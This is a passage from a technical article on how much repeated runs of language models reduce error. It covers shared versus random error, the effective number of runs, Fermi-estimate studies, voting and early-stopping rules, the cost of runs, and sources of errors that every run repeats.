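A single run with half the shared error would have a root-mean-square error of 5.3 days, which is lower than the error from averaging any number of runs in the first row.

The floor of $\mu^2 + A$ is exact for the mean. The median's error converges to the item's median error, which can be much smaller than its mean error if some runs are far off in the same direction.

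Runs with extreme answers were common in older models. *Probing LLM World Models* (Chuang, Narendran and colleagues, 2025) asked ten models questions such as how many marbles fit in a measuring cup, and drew 30 answers to each. For Llama 2 70B, the mean was off by more than 4,500 times the true value on average, while the median was off by about half the true value. For GPT-4, the median was off by 1.00 times the true value, hardly better than the 1.04 times for a single answer at temperature zero.

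### The effective number of runs

For numerical answers, the between-run correlation $\rho$ is the item-level share of the error variance:

$$\rho = \frac{A}{A+B}$$

Over the items, the error of a mean of $N$ runs has variance $A + B/N$. If the answers were fully independent, so that even their item-level errors were unrelated, the mean of $n$ of them would have variance $(A+B)/n$. Setting the two equal and solving for $n$ gives the *effective number of runs*:

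$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

| Between-run correlation | 3 runs | 9 runs | 30 runs | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 7.7 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.906 | 1.07 | 1.09 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

The last row uses the median correlation that Fortuna and Bertalanič measured. The 30 runs are still independent draws given the item, so a value of 1.1 doesn't mean that they influenced or copied one another. The formula compares them with answers that each have a new item-level error, as if each came from a different model with unrelated errors, whereas repeated runs of one model share the same item-level error.

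The effective number describes a model on a set of items, so it has no meaning for one item and can change when the items change. It leaves out the overall bias. It also does not measure how large the errors are, because making the shared and random errors both ten times smaller would leave $\rho$ unchanged.

### 2.51 million estimates

A Fermi problem asks for a quantity that one can only estimate, such as how many units of blood people donate each day. Fortuna and Bertalanič collected 2.51 million answers to 529 such questions from 15 open-weight models (ones anyone can download) with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered in groups of 2 to 30 runs, all with the same prompt, at a temperature of 0.4. Most models answered each question about 350 times in total.

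The true values range from 10⁻²⁹ to 10⁹⁰, so error here is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of the estimate to the true value. An error of 1 is one order of magnitude, or a factor of ten. The consensus was the geometric mean of the estimates, which is the ordinary mean on this scale. The average errors below are means of absolute errors, each capped at 5 orders of magnitude.

Depending on the model, a single run came within a factor of about three of the correct answer on 12–34% of questions and was off by a factor of more than 100 on 30–63%. All 15 models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, typically switching near a million. This trend explained only about 17% of the item-level variance, so most of the shared error was specific to individual questions.

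Averaging groups of 30 runs reduced the mean error by a median of 1.7%, and by 5.4% at most. Fortuna and Bertalanič also simulated groups whose errors had the same sizes but random signs, so that the runs were unbiased on every question. Averaging reduced the error in these simulated groups by 74–79%. This benchmark is generous because it turns all of the shared error into noise, but people usually assume such unbiased errors when they appeal to the wisdom of crowds.

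Dependence between the runs does not explain the shortfall. Within a group, the correlation between the random errors of two runs on the same question was between −0.010 and +0.032. Real groups also did about as well as groups assembled at random from a model's answers to the same question.

With a correlation of 0.906, averaging could remove up to 9.4% of the error variance, which is based on squared errors, but it reduced the absolute error by only 1.7%. Averaging reduces the absolute error only when runs fall on both sides of the truth, and a large shared error keeps them on the same side. For example, if two runs are off by +2 and +3, their mean is off by 2.5, which equals their average error.

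The result held on 500 Fermi questions from the Science Olympiad, where the median reduction was 1.0%. On the 15 container questions from Chuang and colleagues, the median reduction was 2.1%, but one model, gpt-oss-20b, improved by 21.7%. Its between-run correlation on those questions was only 0.19, so the formula predicts a larger gain.

An error in the answer key looks like an error shared by all runs. Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 29 of the 529 questions where the models agreed with one another but not with the key. Removing them changed the models' average shared error by about 5%, so a faulty key is not the main explanation for that error.

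*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, an earlier paper by the same researchers (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026), reported a larger gain from averaging on the same questions, about 6% with five runs. The difference could come from either of two changes in the later paper, which capped errors at 5 orders of magnitude instead of 3 and replaced a program that had misread some answers. In both papers, most of the error is shared across runs.

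### Debate, temperature, mixed models and recalibration

Fortuna and Bertalanič also tested whether debate would reduce the shared error. In each of two rounds, five instances of a model received one another's answers and revised their own. The typical spread within a group fell by 93%, but the item-level variance changed by only about 1%. The average error was 2.281 orders of magnitude for one run, 2.251 for the mean of five and 2.233 after debate. The total improvement was 2.1%, with fifteen times as much generation, and debate made four of the 15 models worse.

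In a second set of tests, instances that revised their answers without seeing any others improved by 0.029 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.021 for those that saw their peers' answers. The gain therefore seems to come from trying again, while the agreement seems to come from seeing the other answers. A software fault showed some instances a wrong number for a peer's answer, but leaving out the affected groups did not change these results.

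Other changes had the following effects on the error of the consensus, in orders of magnitude:

| Change | Compared with | Effect on error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing five models of similar accuracy | Each model in its own group | −0.142 | −0.191 to −0.095 |
| Mixing the same five models | The best of the five in its own group | −0.035 | −0.117 to +0.046 |
| Temperature of 1.0 | Temperature of 0.4 | −0.005 | −0.024 to +0.013 |
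| A different solution method for each run | The same prompt for every run | −0.104 | −0.196 to −0.015 |
| Model lists the factors, a calculator multiplies them | Model does the arithmetic | +0.540 | +0.363 to +0.720 |
| Skipping one layer of the model | Unmodified model | −0.276 | −0.431 to −0.126 |

Mixing models reduced the error by 6.6% because different models share less of their error. Two single answers from different models had a correlation of 0.591, compared with 0.906 for two from the same model. However, none of 4,928 mixtures was significantly better than a group made up only of the most accurate model. Results in the earlier paper were more favorable to mixing, as five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters had an average error of 1.45 together, compared with 1.80 for the best of them alone. The size of the benefit from mixing is therefore less settled than the finding that repetition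 helps little.

Raising the temperature more than quadrupled the spread of answers. It lowered the item-level variance by 3–4% but raised the random variance by a similar amount, so the consensus was no more accurate.

The gain from varying the solution method is uncertain because it is not statistically significant after correcting for the six prompt changes tested. Using a calculator raised the share of answers that were off by a factor of more than 100 from 51.5% to 66.9%, which suggests that the models' main difficulty was choosing the factors. The calculator also lowered the between-run correlation from 0.56 to 0.19, but only because the answers became more erratic, so a low correlation does not by itself indicate quality. Skipping a layer reduced the error by about 11%, but this was tested on only one model and 150 questions.

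Linear recalibration corrects estimates using questions with known answers. Fortuna and Bertalanič fitted a straight line to nine tenths of the questions, predicting the logarithm of the true value from the model's average estimate, and applied it to the remaining tenth. With recalibration, averaging 30 runs gave a median error reduction of 4.3% relative to one uncorrected run, compared with 1.5% without it. The line removed the overall bias but left the item-level variance almost unchanged. It gives the same correction to any two questions with the same estimate, so it can't distinguish a true value of a million from a true value of a billion that the model underestimated.

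### Reasoning and closed models

These results come from fairly small models answering hard questions. Eleven of the 15 models have fewer than 15 billion parameters, and Fortuna and Bertalanič switched off the thinking modes, which let a model reason at length before it answers. The prompts also asked for the final number before the reasoning, so most models had to give an estimate before working it out.

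Whether a model reasons before answering probably affects how much voting helps. In their earlier paper, two models that always reason first, regardless of the prompt, had a lower between-run correlation on mathematics and knowledge questions than the others (0.66 against 0.81). Voting over 30 runs raised the two models' accuracy by 7.2 and 2.8 points, while the other models' accuracy changed by a point or less in either direction.

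Closed models showed larger gains in a small study. Brenne and Meske (2026), in *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd*, gave GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 five Fermi problems and three business forecasts, with 30 runs per model and task. Based on their published figures, taking the mean of the 30 runs reduced error by a median of about 18% compared with the average single run, with reductions from zero to 94% across the 24 combinations of model and task.

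| Task | Model | Average error of one run | Error of the mean of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units of blood donated each day | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.2% | 1.1% |
| Units of blood donated each day | GPT-5 | 20.1% | 9.4% |
| Cost of rebuilding New York's subway | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 420.6% | 403.1% |
| Gasoline a car uses in its lifetime | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.0% | 85.8% |
| An online retailer's share price in 2024 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22.6% | 22.6% |

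Gemini's blood estimates fell on both sides of the true value, so their errors mostly cancelled. The 1.1% error in their mean was also partly luck, since the scatter of the 30 answers implies a standard error of nearly 5% of the true value. Claude's share-price forecasts varied little. The error of their mean equals the average error of a single run to the cent, so all 30 forecasts must have been on the same side of the actual price.

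### Numbers that are already on the page

To answer a Fermi problem, a model has to rely on what it learned in training, and if it learned a quantity incorrectly, that error can affect every run. The shared error may be far smaller when the model extracts a number from a clear document, because the number is in the text.

*Towards LLM-Powered Automation of a Dark Matter Constraint Repository* (Yuan and Ramanathan, 2026) measured extraction errors on the same logarithmic scale. Claude Fable 5 read 100 physics papers twice and extracted curves, usually from figures, that show which properties of dark matter an experiment has ruled out. For 92 of the papers, the results of both runs could be compared with a curve in a public repository. The median error was 0.028 orders of magnitude in one run and 0.039 in the other, or about 7% and 9%. In the Fermi study, the median error of a single answer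 was 1.86 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 70.

Some of the remaining difference may not be the model's error, because people traced many of the reference curves from the same figures. A check of ten references based on tables or text found a typical gap of about 0.03.

Even so, most of the small error that remained was the same in both runs. The error on a typical paper changed by 0.002 between them, so averaging would have removed very little. On seven papers, the error changed by 0.1 or more. The two largest changes occurred because the model chose a different physical scenario or rescaled the values differently, and a consensus over more runs might help in such cases.

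Results are worse when a document requires interpretation or arithmetic. On the artificial trial schedules of Vinjamuri and colleagues, the median error over all time points was +4 days. Units can also cause large shared errors. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026), a paper on data mined from scientific papers, points out that misread unit prefixes and lost decimal points multiply a value by a constant. If every run reads "€ thousand" as "€", the consensus will be too small by a factor of 1,000.

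### Repeated runs are not new data points

Researchers sometimes count repeated runs as separate observations, which can make a result look far more certain than it is. Gallo, Baiocchi and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing best practices in large language model research*, reanalysed a study of whether GPT-3.5 favors prestigious universities when it reviews medical abstracts. The original researchers paired each of 30 abstracts with each of 30 university affiliations and prompted the model 250 times per pair, producing 225,000 decisions. The model accepted 38.4% of abstracts with top-tier affiliations, 37.5% with mid-tier affiliations and 36.7% with low-tier affiliations.

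These small differences are highly significant if all 225,000 decisions are treated as independent. Gallo and colleagues instead used a statistical model that allows decisions on the same abstract, or with the same affiliation, to resemble one another. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference from the mid-tier universities.

| Compared with mid-tier | Treating runs as independent | Allowing for correlation |
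|---|---|---|
| Top-tier odds ratio (95% interval) | 1.04 (1.02–1.06), p < 0.001 | 1.07 (0.95–1.22), p = 0.27 |
| Low-tier odds ratio (95% interval) | 0.97 (0.95–0.99), p = 0.002 | 0.94 (0.83–1.07), p = 0.36 |

The correlation between runs was 0.69, so by the formula above, the 250 runs carried only as much information as 1.45 independent ones. Gallo and colleagues compare the mistake of treating the runs as independent to asking one forgetful person the same question 250 times and reporting the answers as a survey of 250 people. The corrected analysis does not show that the model is unbiased, because they estimate that a study of this size had only a 33% chance of detecting a difference of 5 percentage points. Using more abstracts would have raised that chance, but extra runs would have barely helped.

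In reply to earlier criticism, the original researchers had argued that repeated responses might count as independent samples. But *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a paper on LLM research in psychology, notes that these responses are not independent in the way answers from different people are.

The right calculation depends on whether the researcher wants to predict results on new cases or measure them on the cases tested. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. Treating a model's 495 runs as independent gave a confidence interval about half the correct width for predicting performance on new problems. The same interval was about twice the correct width for performance on those 99 problems alone, because it treated lasting differences in difficulty between problems as random variation. In the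 affiliation study, 250 runs show quite precisely how GPT-3.5 treats those particular combinations, but provide little information about other abstracts.

Repetition is more useful for comparing two models on the same questions. Both models usually find the same questions hard, so much of the variation between questions cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, and random error makes up more of what is left. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) uses the example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If a model solves half of them, another model's score must differ by about 11 percentage points to be significant when the analysis ignores that both answered the same questions. Comparing the models question by question lowers this threshold to about 8 points, and also averaging over many runs lowers it to between 2 and 4.

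## How many runs to buy

Extra runs remove only random error. Each one usually removes less than the one before but costs about as much, so the best number of runs is often small. That number depends on the cost of a run, how quickly the majority answer stops changing, and how much a corrected error is worth.

### What a run costs

Providers of hosted models charge by the token, and output, including any written reasoning, costs more than input (the instructions and the document). Repeated runs send the same input, so the provider can cache the processed input and charge much less to reuse it. OpenAI's price page, *Flagship models*, lists gpt-6.1-sol at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Storing input for 30 minutes costs $2.50 per million tokens, and each reuse costs $0.10 per million.

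Suppose someone extracts data from 1,000 court judgments. Each judgment, including the instructions, is 20,000 tokens, or about 15,000 English words. A run on one judgment might produce 1,000 tokens if the model returns only the extracted data, or 10,000 if it reasons at length.

| Bill for 1,000 judgments | 1 run | 3 runs | 5 runs | 9 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short output, no caching | $50 | $150 | $250 | $450 |
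| Short output, caching | $60 | $84 | $108 | $156 |
| Long output, no caching | $140 | $420 | $700 | $1,260 |
| Long output, caching | $150 | $354 | $558 | $966 |

With short outputs, nine cached runs cost about as much as three uncached ones. Caching saves proportionally less when the output is long, because every run has to generate its own reasoning. If all nine requests go out at once, they may all miss the cache and each incur the storage price, which would raise the short-output bill from $156 to $540. Sending one request first and the others shortly afterwards avoids this.

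The delay from extra runs depends on whether they run in parallel. Nine parallel runs take only as long as the slowest one, but nine runs in sequence take as long as all of them combined. Providers also charge more for speed. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, jobs that can wait for batch processing cost half the normal price, and a fast mode for Claude Opus 5.5 costs double. Three batch runs therefore cost one and a half times as much as one ordinary run.

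Some runs cost money without producing a vote. In *Funnel of Thoughts*, Park, Han and colleagues (2026) drew 115,200 runs from six open reasoning models on competition mathematics. Only 2.1% of the runs never reached an answer, but these averaged 31,319 tokens, compared with 5,575 for correct runs. They used nearly 10% of all the tokens, calculated from the published averages. A parallel vote must also wait for these runs or go ahead without them. A limit on output length reduces the waste, but a limit that is too low also cuts off runs that would have answered.

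Malformed outputs also increase the number of runs needed. If 5% of outputs are unusable, getting five valid votes takes 5.26 runs on average. Replacing a lost vote matters most in small groups, because losing one of three votes leaves two, which can tie.

### Why each further run buys less

Suppose each run answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability $q$. Two more runs can change a majority vote over $2m-1$ runs only if the leader is one vote ahead and both new votes go against it. Subtracting the cases where a right answer loses its lead from those where it gains one gives

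$$P_{2m+1} - P_{2m-1} = (2q-1)\binom{2m-1}{m}\,\big(q(1-q)\big)^m$$

When $q$ is 0.8, going from one run to three adds 9.6 percentage points. The next three pairs of runs add 4.6, 2.5 and 1.4 points. Each gain is less than $4q(1-q)$ times the previous one, so the gains keep shrinking. When $q$ is below one half, the formula gives losses, which shrink in the same way.

Adding one run to an odd number of runs doesn't make a two-way vote more accurate if a coin toss settles ties. With more than two possible answers, the extra run can help, starting with the fourth. In the earlier example, where the right answer has a probability of 0.4 and three wrong ones have 0.2 each, a plurality vote is right 44.8% of the time with three runs, 48.6% with four and 50.9% with five.

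Li and Long measured the effect on all 1,319 GSM8K test problems with Qwen2.5-7B. The error counts below follow from their published rates.

| Runs per problem | Wrong answers | Errors removed per added run | Average tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 131 | – | 257 |
| 3 | 110 | 10.5 | 767 |
| 5 | 101 | 4.5 | 1,277 |
| 9 | 92 | 2.3 | 2,298 |
| 17 | 89 | 0.4 | 4,338 |

The last eight runs nearly doubled the cost and removed three errors, a difference chance could easily produce. The gains shrank even faster for gpt-4.1-mini, which made 73 errors with one run, 54 with three, 52 with five and 51 with nine.

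### Stopping when the votes agree

A five-run vote can stop as soon as one answer has three votes, because the remaining runs can't change the winner. If each run is right 90% of the time on a yes-or-no question, stopping early takes 3.3 runs on average and always returns the same answer as the full vote. It saves money but adds delay, because the runs have to go one after another. A compromise is to send three runs at once and buy two more only if their answers differ, which takes 3.5 runs on average in the same example.

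The saving is smaller when one run extracts many fields. If three runs disagree on 5% of fields, and the disagreements are unrelated, 64% of documents with 20 fields will have at least one disputed field. Asking again about only the disputed fields would be cheaper, but it changes the prompt, so the new answers may follow a different distribution.

Other rules stop before the outcome is certain. The best known is Adaptive-Consistency, which Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Sample Step by Step*, introduced. It works as follows:

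1. Draw a run and add its answer to the count.
2. Take the counts of the two leading answers, $v_1$ and $v_2$.
3. Calculate the confidence that the model gives the leader more often than the runner-up.
4. Stop if this confidence exceeds 95% or the number of runs has reached 40. Otherwise, draw another run.

For the third step, let $q$ be the leader's share of the votes that would go to one of these two answers over very many runs. The rule treats all values of $q$ as equally plausible at the start. After the votes are in, the confidence is

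$$\frac{\int_{1/2}^{1} q^{v_1}(1-q)^{v_2}\,dq}{\int_{0}^{1} q^{v_1}(1-q)^{v_2}\,dq}$$

When all the votes agree, this simplifies to $1-(1/2)^{v_1+1}$. Three votes to none give 93.75%, which is just too little, and four to none give 96.9%. Each vote for the runner-up delays the stop:

| Votes for the runner-up | Earliest stop | Runs | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4–0 | 4 | 96.9% |
| 1 | 6–1 | 7 | 96.5% |
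| 2 | 8–2 | 10 | 96.7% |
| 3 | 9–3 | 12 | 95.4% |

The percentages measure confidence that an answer is the model's most likely one, not that it is true. If a judgment first states a penalty and later reduces it, and every run extracts the original figure, the rule will stop after four runs with 96.9% confidence in a wrong number. A shared error makes the rule stop sooner because the runs agree.

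In the original tests, Adaptive-Consistency needed an average of 10 runs instead of 40 with GPT-3.5 Turbo, and accuracy fell from 76.4% to 76.2%. With Vicuna-13B, a weaker model whose answers varied more, it needed an average of 21.7 runs. These savings depend on the baseline of 40 runs. With a baseline of five, the method can save at most one run, because it never stops before the fourth.

Li and Long tested a simpler rule, which stops when the leading answer is three votes ahead or after nine runs. On the held-out half of GSM8K, it made as many errors as a vote over 17 runs (48 of 660) with 21% of the tokens. On the other half, it made four more errors than the 17-run vote. Part of the saving comes from the limit of nine runs, since a fixed vote over nine runs uses 47% fewer tokens than one over 17. On the full set, the rule used 40% as many tokens as the fixed nine-run vote and made 93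 errors instead of 92.

### Stopping rules with a guarantee

*Strategic Self-Consistency* (Qiu, Artola Velasco and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) points out that Adaptive-Consistency with a 95% threshold can pick the model's most likely answer less than 95% of the time. The rule checks the votes after every run, which gives it many chances to stop while a less likely answer happens to be ahead. Suppose a model answers "yes" 55% of the time and "no" 45%. The rule stops with "no" ahead 4–0 in 4.1% of cases and 6–1 in another 1.8%. These two outcomes alone total 5.9%, above the intended 5% limit on picking the less likely answer.

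Qiu and colleagues also describe a stricter rule that does limit the chance of a wrong leader, to a chosen level $\delta$. With $K$ possible answers, it stops when

$$\frac{(1/2)^{v_1+v_2}}{\int_0^1 q^{v_1}(1-q)^{v_2}\,dq} \le \frac{\delta}{K-1}$$

The left side compares how well the votes fit an exact tie between the two answers with how well they fit all possible splits on average. At $\delta = 0.05$, the rule needs eight unanimous votes when there are two possible answers and ten when there are four.

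Less efficient guarantees require far more runs. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) derives a rule that, at the same error level, needs at least 53 runs before it can stop, even if they all agree. The paper's budget was 20 runs per question, so the rule would never have stopped early.

Rules also differ in what they certify. Ota, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *CITE*, test whether an answer chosen in advance is the model's most likely one. Their guarantee holds however the user decides when to stop, and the user does not need to know all possible answers beforehand. They distinguish it from a guarantee that the answer is correct. *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) certifies a stricter condition, that an answer has more than half the probability, and reports higher accuracy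 than CITE with fewer tokens on average.

No rule that sees only the answers can settle a close contest cheaply. If the top two answers have probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of runs needed for a small error probability $\delta$ is roughly

$$\frac{2(p_1+p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}\,\ln\frac{1}{\delta}$$

With probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3 and $\delta = 0.05$, this comes to about 420 runs, and halving the gap between the probabilities would roughly quadruple that number. *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number by using more of each run's output. At the end of a run on a multiple-choice question, the method records the probability the model gives each option, such as 43% for B and 26% for A, which provides more information than the chosen letter alone. On the multiple-choice test MMLU-Redux, it needed 46.4–95.6% fewer runs than rules that use only the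 answers. The method requires a known list of possible answers and access to the model's probabilities.

A provider that sells the whole voting procedure and charges per run has a reason to do more runs than necessary. Qiu and colleagues found that such a provider can inflate the number of runs while appearing to follow its stopping rule, and that even the best possible audit leaves room to overcharge. Customers can avoid this problem by requesting the runs and counting the votes themselves.

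### Learning from earlier questions

Adaptive-Consistency starts every question without an estimate of how much the model's answers vary. In *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers*, Huang, Ma and Zhou (2026) instead start with an estimate based on the answer distributions from similar earlier questions and update it after each run.

The case of two possible answers shows why this helps. If the more likely answer is known to have probability $p$, though not which answer it is, the best rule is to stop when the leader is ahead by

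$$\left\lceil \frac{\ln\big((1-\delta)/\delta\big)}{\ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)} \right\rceil$$

votes, where the brackets mean rounding up. For 95% confidence, this is two votes if $p$ is 0.9, three if it is 0.8 and eight if it is 0.6. A fixed lead of three, as in Li and Long's rule, is therefore a sensible choice for a model that usually gives its preferred answer about 80% of the time.

Huang, Ma and Zhou simulated a question with eight possible answers, where the most likely had a probability of 50% and the next 20%. Given these probabilities, their method needed 12.4 runs at a threshold of 95% and found the most likely answer 96.4% of the time. Adaptive-Consistency was too strict at that threshold, using 24.6 runs and finding the most likely answer 99.5% of the time. At 70% it was too lenient. It always stopped after one run, because a count of 1–0 already gives 75% confidence, and found the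 most likely answer only 50.4% of the time.

On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, the method learned from 70% of the questions and was tested on the rest. With Qwen-2.5-72B and a threshold of 95%, it stopped after one run on every question and was right 86.3% of the time, while Adaptive-Consistency averaged 5.28 runs per question and was right 87.2% of the time. In effect, the method had learned that this model rarely changes its answer, so voting would add little. The method needs records from similar questions, and the paper does not establish how well it works when those records are misleading.

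### Cutting runs short and skipping the vote

Stopping rules decide how many runs to start, but a program can also save compute by ending unpromising runs early. Park and colleagues start 32 runs in parallel and check them at fixed points. If a run has already given an answer, it stops and its answer counts as a vote. Among the others, the program drops those with the highest density of words such as "Wait", "Actually" and "perhaps". These words were more common in runs that ended with a wrong answer or no answer.

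This method matched the full vote's outcome, right or wrong, in all but 20 of 3,600 combinations of model and problem. It corrected 12 wrong results and made 8 right ones wrong. In a test on a live server, it took 37.6% less time. It roughly halved the computation for attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the earlier ones, but reduced the whole model's computation by only 28.8%.

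On easier problems, where the votes agree quickly, Adaptive-Consistency saved more attention computation than cutting runs short did. It saved 65% on the MATH-500 problems, compared with 41%. On harder problems, from the 2025 AIME competition, it saved less, 42% compared with 58%.

A gate determines whether to vote on a given problem. Yang and colleagues built one for very small models, in which they had found that voting often turned right answers wrong. The model first answers once at temperature zero. A program then checks signals such as the length of the prompt and the average gap between the two most likely tokens. If these suggest that a vote is unlikely to correct the answer, the single answer stands. Otherwise the model produces four more answers, so the average number of runs per problem is $1 + 4p$, where $p$ is the share of problems that go to a vote.

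| Model | Votes skipped | Computation removed | Accuracy kept with the gate | Accuracy kept without ever voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 86.0% | 69% | 98.1% | 95% |
| Qwen, compressed | 99.3% | 79% | 98.7% | 97% |
| Gemma | 44.7% | 36% | 98.8% | 83% |
| Gemma, compressed | 57.9% | 46% | 98.5% | 85% |

Both accuracy columns show accuracy as a share of what voting on every problem achieves. The gate removed the most computation on Qwen, but the last column, calculated from the published accuracies, shows that never voting would have worked almost as well there. The Gemma results are more informative because voting produced a real gain, and the gate kept most of it while removing 36–46% of the computation.

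How much accuracy the gate keeps is uncertain. The 95% intervals reach down to 76–86%, and Yang and colleagues chose each gate's threshold on the same problems they used to evaluate it. If the first answer can't serve as one of the five votes, the gate removes 25–79% of the computation instead of 36–79%.

### Which items deserve more runs

Given a fixed budget for a whole dataset, the natural idea is to spend more on items where the runs disagree. Li and Long worked out the best allocation for someone who knows each item's answer probabilities and which answer is right. They start from their upper limit on the chance of a wrong vote, $(m-1)e^{-bs}$, where $m$ is the number of possible answers, $b$ the number of runs and $s$ grows as the right answer pulls ahead of its closest rival. If a run has to lower this limit by at least $\lambda$ to be worth its price, an item whose right answer leads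 should get

$$b = \max\left\{1,\ \frac{1}{s}\ln\frac{(m-1)\,s}{\lambda}\right\}$$

runs, which they round up to an odd number. All other items get one run. For yes-or-no items and a $\lambda$ of one percentage point, the formula gives:

| Chance that one run is right | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs to buy | 1 | 1 | 35 | 15 | 9 | 5 |

These numbers come from an upper bound that overstates the error, so the pattern matters more than the exact values. The money should go to items where the vote is close but the most likely answer is right. But when a single run has a 0.55 chance of being right, the right answer's lead is so small that each extra run barely reduces the error.

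The first and third columns of the table also show why no one can follow this allocation from vote counts alone. Items at 0.40 and 0.60 both produce votes that split about 60 to 40, so telling them apart requires knowing the correct answer. A program without labels would buy 35 runs for both, and the gain on one item would exactly cancel the loss on the other.

Li and Long also tested a version that estimates closeness from three initial runs, without labels. With a target of nine runs per problem, it made 42 errors on 659 problems using 8.2 runs on average, while a fixed vote over nine made 44. With a target of five, its error rate was 8.0%, against 7.0% for a fixed vote over five, because the three initial runs took up most of the five.

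Labels can still help decide how many runs to buy for each type of item. If a labelled sample shows that voting makes penalties more accurate but citations less accurate, one can buy five runs for penalties and one for citations without knowing the correct answers for new documents.

### Choosing a number from a pilot

Vinjamuri and colleagues chose three runs based on cost and agreement between runs. With a pilot on labelled items, researchers can base the choice on errors instead. The runs for a pilot are cheap, and the labels usually cost more. Li and Long's 38,871 calls to gpt-4.1-mini, for example, cost $14.28 in total.

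1. Draw a random sample of the documents to be processed and have someone establish the correct answers. Fields in the same document tend to go wrong together, so 400 documents with one labelled field each are more informative than 40 documents with ten.

2. Run every document as many times as you could afford in production, for example nine. The same nine runs also show what one, three or five would have achieved. Averaging over all 84 ways to choose three runs out of nine gives a steadier estimate than using only the first three.

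3. Record the full cost of each option, including failed outputs, caching and waiting time. Include an early-stopping rule among the options, since the stored runs allow you to replay it.

4. Compare the options item by item. Suppose that, on 400 fields, three runs correct 18 errors of a single run and introduce 6 new ones. The net gain is 12 fields with a standard error of about 5 (the square root of 18 + 6), which is unlikely to be chance. If five runs then correct 7 more and lose 5, the net gain of 2 has a standard error of 3.5, so there is no good evidence for buying them.

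5. Set the gain against the price. In the bill for 1,000 judgments, going from three cached runs to five costs $24 with short outputs. If that corrects four fields, each correction costs $6, and paying a person to check the disputed fields might be a better use of the money.

6. Measure the chosen option's error rate on labelled items that played no part in the choice.

For numerical answers, the average error of the median takes the place of the number of wrong fields.

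Comparing results on the same items in the fourth step greatly reduces the number of items needed. Li and Long needed 935 GSM8K problems to establish that nine runs of Qwen beat one. They would have needed about 21,000 if they had waited until separate confidence limits for the two error rates no longer overlapped.

Very small pilots give unstable answers about how many runs to buy. When Li and Long repeatedly drew 32 problems from a set of 192, a single run was the best choice for gpt-4.1-mini in 48% of the draws, and three runs were best in the rest. With 96 problems, three runs were best in 93.5% of the draws, but 96 problems were still too few to estimate the error rate precisely. In one such pilot, the chosen option was wrong on 2.1% of problems, but the method could guarantee only that the true rate was below 21.9%. That guarantee is deliberately cautious because it must hold whenever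 the user stops labelling. An ordinary confidence interval would be narrower.

The final check on new items guards against choosing an option that was merely lucky. Li and Long repeatedly picked the option that looked best on 150 problems and calculated an ordinary 95% upper limit for its error rate. The error rate on the remaining problems exceeded that limit in 8–9% of trials when they chose among four or five numbers of runs, and in about 22% when they also varied prompts and temperatures, for 25 or 27 options in all.

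## Errors that every run repeats

Runs differ only in the model's random choice of tokens. They share the same document, the steps that turned it into text, the instructions and the model itself, so an error that comes from any of these can recur in every run.

### Where a shared error enters

In *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, Gun (2026) traced such errors in a sample of 15,600 annual reports from US companies. The task was to decide whether a report states a numerical covenant threshold, a limit in a loan agreement such as a maximum ratio of debt to earnings. Four open models each read the same selected passages once, with the same prompt. Two stronger LLMs then read some of the reports in full and found a threshold in 16 of 220 reports for which all four models had answered "no". The first four were different models, not repeated runs of one, but the causes of their shared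 errors would have affected repeated runs in the same way.

In eight of the 16 cases, the instructions did not match Gun's own definition. For example, some loan agreements limit dividends unless the company meets a financial test. Gun counts that test as a threshold but told the models to list restrictions on the borrower's actions under another heading. The clause fits both descriptions, and a model that lists it as a restriction in one run will probably do so again in the next.

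In five more cases, the threshold was missing from the models' input. A program had selected passages by keywords and patterns, keeping a median of 12% of each document's characters, and had left out the clause with the threshold.

The last three errors arose after the models had answered. In two, the threshold was a formula, which a later rule did not count as a number. In the third, all four models correctly extracted a minimum interest coverage ratio of 2:1 from a sentence that ran across a page break. Their quotations left out the page number and header that interrupted the sentence, so a program that checks quotations against the text rejected all four.

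Text recognition can cause similar errors. In *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature*, Romanov, Bax and Niederer (2026) ran each of seven models five times on each of 18 research papers to extract measurements of how strongly calcium binds to a heart-muscle protein. Two papers were available only as images, and text recognition corrupted their exponents. If 10⁶ becomes 106, every run that relies on the converted text starts from a value nearly 10,000 times too small. Some of the hardest papers were also misleading as written, because the value the researchers wanted was in the running text while the tables listed other, sometimes contradictory constants.

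Errors that come from a model's learned habits are harder to trace. On one paper from 1987, Claude Opus 4.7 got every expected value wrong in all five runs, while Kimi K2.6 got 94.3% right, so the information was in the paper. Romanov and colleagues say that the older terminology of 1980s papers causes problems for a model trained to follow instructions faithfully, but they do not apply that explanation to this paper specifically.

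### Why comparing runs does not reveal it

In the first section's notation ($x_i = t + b + e_i$), the difference between two runs is

$$x_i - x_j = e_i - e_j$$

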